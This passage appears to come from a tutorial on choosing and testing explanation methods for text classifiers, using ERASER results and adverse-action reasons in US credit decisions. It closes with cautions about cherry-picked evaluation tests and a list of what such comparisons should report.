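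Liao and colleagues suggest using the experts' ratings as weights. Suppose method A scores 0.8 on completeness and 0.4 on compactness (giving only necessary information), and method B scores 0.5 and 0.75. A has the higher weighted total with the ratings for auditing (4.71 to 4.46), but B does with the ratings for decision support (4.04 to 3.81).

The example shows how the choice of method can depend on what the explanation is for, but the weighted totals mean little. A rating of 4 need not mean "twice as important as 2", and an explanation that is wrong about the model can make up the lost points by being short. The ratings seem more useful for deciding which criterion to test first.

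### Three uses on ERASER's results

Suppose ERASER's classifiers for Movie Reviews and e-SNLI were the developer's own. For each of three uses, the table lists a claim, a test, and the methods ranked from best to worst.

| Use | Claim | Test | Movie Reviews | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help a moderator find the relevant passage | People would mark these words | AUPRC (higher is better) | Attention 0.417, gradient 0.385, LIME 0.280 | LIME 0.513, gradient 0.416, attention 0.395 |
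| Find every word the model depends on | The prediction loses its support without these words | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | LIME 0.187, gradient 0.142, attention 0.129 | LIME 0.437, gradient 0.180, attention 0.105 |
| Give the shortest text that supports the decision | These words alone are enough | Sufficiency (lower is better) | LIME 0.093, attention 0.097, gradient 0.112 | LIME 0.389, gradient 0.472, attention 0.583 |

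DeYoung and colleagues did not publish error bars. With the standard deviation of 0.2 assumed earlier, a gap has to be about 0.03 on Movie Reviews to reach twice its standard error, but only 0.004 on the much larger e-SNLI.

Neely and colleagues describe a social media user who appeals after a model removes their post as misinformation. A moderator then has to read the whole post to find the problem, and highlights could save time. If the moderator only needs to find the passage, the highlight only has to be right about the text, so the right test is agreement with human highlights. On AUPRC, which measures this agreement, attention scores best on Movie Reviews and LIME scores best on e-SNLI, so the right method for this use depends on the data.

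Attention beats the gradient by 0.032 on Movie Reviews, which is barely above the threshold and comes from a single trained classifier, so either would be a reasonable choice. LIME is hardly better than random scores there (0.280 against 0.259). Because the claim isn't about the model, the developer could also train a separate model to find such passages. Measuring whether moderators reach correct decisions faster would be the decisive test.

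The moderator needs a different test to find out whether the model had a good reason to flag the post. If the model flagged it because of the username but the software highlighted the most dubious sentence, the highlight would still score well on AUPRC, and the moderator would wrongly conclude that the model had based its decision on what the post said.

An auditor might need to find every word the model depends on. LIME has the best comprehensiveness score on both datasets, leading by 0.045 on Movie Reviews and 0.257 on e-SNLI, and both gaps are well above the threshold.

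But a rationale with high comprehensiveness can still omit a word that the classifier needs, as with "never dull", and only sufficiency would reveal the omission. An auditor should therefore require good scores on both tests. If the auditor also wants the words that count against the prediction, the test should measure the size of the change in either direction.

For a developer who wants the shortest supporting text, the sufficiency scores on Movie Reviews are too close to decide between methods. LIME ranks first by 0.004, and even the gradient is only 0.019 behind. It would take about 10,000 reviews for a gap of 0.004 to reach twice its standard error. The developer could run that many, since sufficiency requires no human annotations, but no reader would notice such a small difference. The amount of computation is a better tie-breaker, and it favours attention, which requires no extra runs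 of the classifier.

On e-SNLI, LIME has a clear lead of 0.083, but the words it selects do not support the model's decision very well. Its score of 0.389 corresponds to an average fall in probability of 0.47 when the model sees only those words, once the extra zero in ERASER's average is removed. A developer should set a minimum standard as well as rank the methods, and be prepared for no method to meet it.

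ERASER's average also doesn't measure how short a supporting text can be. A more direct test would be to count how many of the top-ranked words are needed to keep, say, 90% of the original probability. The developer would have to fix that percentage in advance.

### Reasons for denying credit

In those three cases the developer decides what the explanation should state, but in consumer credit this is partly set by US law. A lender that turns down an application must give the applicant the "principal reasons" or say that the applicant can ask for them. This duty comes from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and from Regulation B, which implements the act.

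According to Shanklin and colleagues, the official interpretation requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, and forbids leaving out a principal reason. It does not require the lender to explain how a factor counted against the applicant or to use any one method for choosing the reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, and a 2026 rule changed other parts of Regulation B, but the duty to give reasons remains.

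Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, start with a model that predicts the probability of default. The lender declines applicants whose probability is above a threshold. The procedure compares a declined applicant with a reference applicant whom the lender would approve, and divides the difference between their scores among the factors. The score $f$ is the log-odds of default, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With two factors, the first factor's share is

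$$E_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\{\big[f(D,D) - f(A,D)\big] + \big[f(D,A) - f(A,A)\big]\Big\}$$

Here $D$ is the declined applicant's value of a factor and $A$ is the approved applicant's. The formula averages the effect of changing the first factor over both values of the second, which gives a Shapley value with the approved applicant as the baseline. For $K$ factors it requires $2^K$ model runs, which Nair and colleagues consider feasible up to about 20 factors, or roughly a million runs.

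Their illustration uses simulated data with ten predictors and a threshold of 0.25. One declined applicant has a default probability of 0.294, and the reference has 0.016. They combine the ten predictors into five factors because several measure nearly the same thing. Credit age (the time since the applicant's first loan or card) accounts for 59.4% of the difference in log-odds and recent credit inquiries for 36.2%, so a notice with two reasons would name these two factors.

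Shanklin and colleagues show how the procedure can leave out important factors. Suppose a short credit history and high utilization (using much of the available credit) raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The formula gives the credit history $\tfrac{1}{2}\{[4 - 0] + [0 - 0]\} = 2$, and utilization also gets 2. A notice with two reasons therefore names late payments and inquiries.

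| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds from correcting this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the credit bureau had recorded the utilization wrongly, correcting that error would help this applicant more than correcting either factor on the notice. But the notice gives the applicant no reason to check the utilization figure.

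Ranking factors by the last column would not solve the problem. The top two would be credit history and utilization, and correcting both would lower the log-odds by only 4. Correcting late payments and inquiries would lower them by 5.5, and correcting utilization and late payments would lower them by 7, the most of any pair. Choosing the pair with the largest drop amounts to using comprehensiveness, with factors set to the reference applicant's values instead of deleted. However, a notice naming that pair would omit credit history, which is just as responsible as utilization for the joint effect. A lender could have trouble reconciling that omission with the rule against leaving out a principal reason.

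Ranking factors by correcting them one at a time also fails when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, because correcting only one leaves the penalty in place. The words "exciting" and "dazzling" are redundant in the same way.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the legal context settles one choice and leaves another open. It favours a reference applicant close to the approval line, because the notice has to explain why the lender declined the application instead of approving it, and one of its purposes is to show applicants where they fell short. One of the official examples compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The procedure allows such a reference, but the illustration uses an applicant far inside the approved region, with a default probability of 0.016 when anything up to 0.25 would pass. Nair and colleagues see practical difficulties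 with using the nearest point on the line as the reference, since the line is an estimate and each applicant would need a different reference.

The law requires accurate reasons but does not specify what makes them "principal reasons", so it leaves open how to treat joint effects. If the term means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility, it makes sense to divide joint effects among the factors, which avoids counting the same effect twice. The principal reasons may be different factors if the term means those that best help applicants find errors and improve their chances.

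Exact arithmetic is also not enough to determine what to write in the notice. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that shares can add up perfectly even when the reference is inappropriate. The shares may not identify the precise reason either. A large share for a group of revolving-credit features could come from high utilization, a high balance or a low limit, and the applicant would need to do something different in each case.

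### The risk of a flattering test

If the intended use determines the test, a company could describe that use so that its own method wins. In ERASER's results, attention, the gradient and LIME each rank first on some test and dataset, so a company selling any of them could truthfully report a first place. Even if three methods were equally good, a given method would rank first at least once in three unrelated tests 70% of the time, and in five tests 87% of the time.

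Requiring everyone to use the same test would remove the freedom to choose a test, but the resulting ranking would be wrong for some uses, and developers could optimise their methods for that test. Averaging several tests still leaves someone free to choose the weights.

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, show that even within a single test, seemingly innocent changes to the settings can greatly change the results. They found this across several datasets, models and explanation methods, and propose ranking the methods over many settings instead of one. This works well for settings unrelated to the claim being tested, such as which neutral value replaces a missing word. It would not help with the choice between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, because they test different claims and a ranking averaged over both would not properly test either.

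The objection is strongest when a developer picks the test after seeing the results. Writing down the claim and the test beforehand prevents this and lets critics check whether the two match. For example, they don't match if a company claims that its highlights show every word the model depends on but reports only AUPRC.

A developer can still choose a convenient claim. For example, a lender might prefer a method whose reasons are hard to dispute. It therefore helps if someone with different interests, such as a regulator or a customer, has a say in choosing the claim. Publishing the results of the other common tests would also make it easier to spot a choice that happens to favor the method.

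### What to report

Besides the claim and the test, a comparison should report the following:

- **A random baseline, averaged over several runs.** On e-SNLI, attention's sufficiency of 0.583 is worse than the 0.487 for random scores, which nobody could tell from the first number alone.
- **Several rationale lengths, separately as well as averaged.** The people Krishna and colleagues interviewed looked at five to ten features. A method that wins only when it can highlight half the text is of little use to such readers.
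- **Several random seeds, for both the model and any method that samples.** Neely and colleagues trained three copies of each model, which is better than one. But if two methods are equally good, the same one will still win on all three copies 25% of the time. With five copies, this falls to about 6%.
- **How the test removed words.** Deletion, masking and infilling can produce different rankings. The report should also mention any normalization of the scores and how gradient methods combined a token's values into one number.
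- **The computing cost, in runs of the model per explanation.** *Beyond Technocratic XAI* notes that people often overlook this cost, although it affects who can benefit from explanations.

The method with the best score may take too much computation to use. Krishna and colleagues used 500 altered copies of each news text for LIME. At that rate, a service that explained 100,000 posts a day would need 50 million extra model runs a day. Using fewer copies would take less computation but could make the scores less stable. Krishna and colleagues chose 500 by increasing the number until the scores hardly changed. The same check would show whether LIME scored worse than another method only because it used too few copies.
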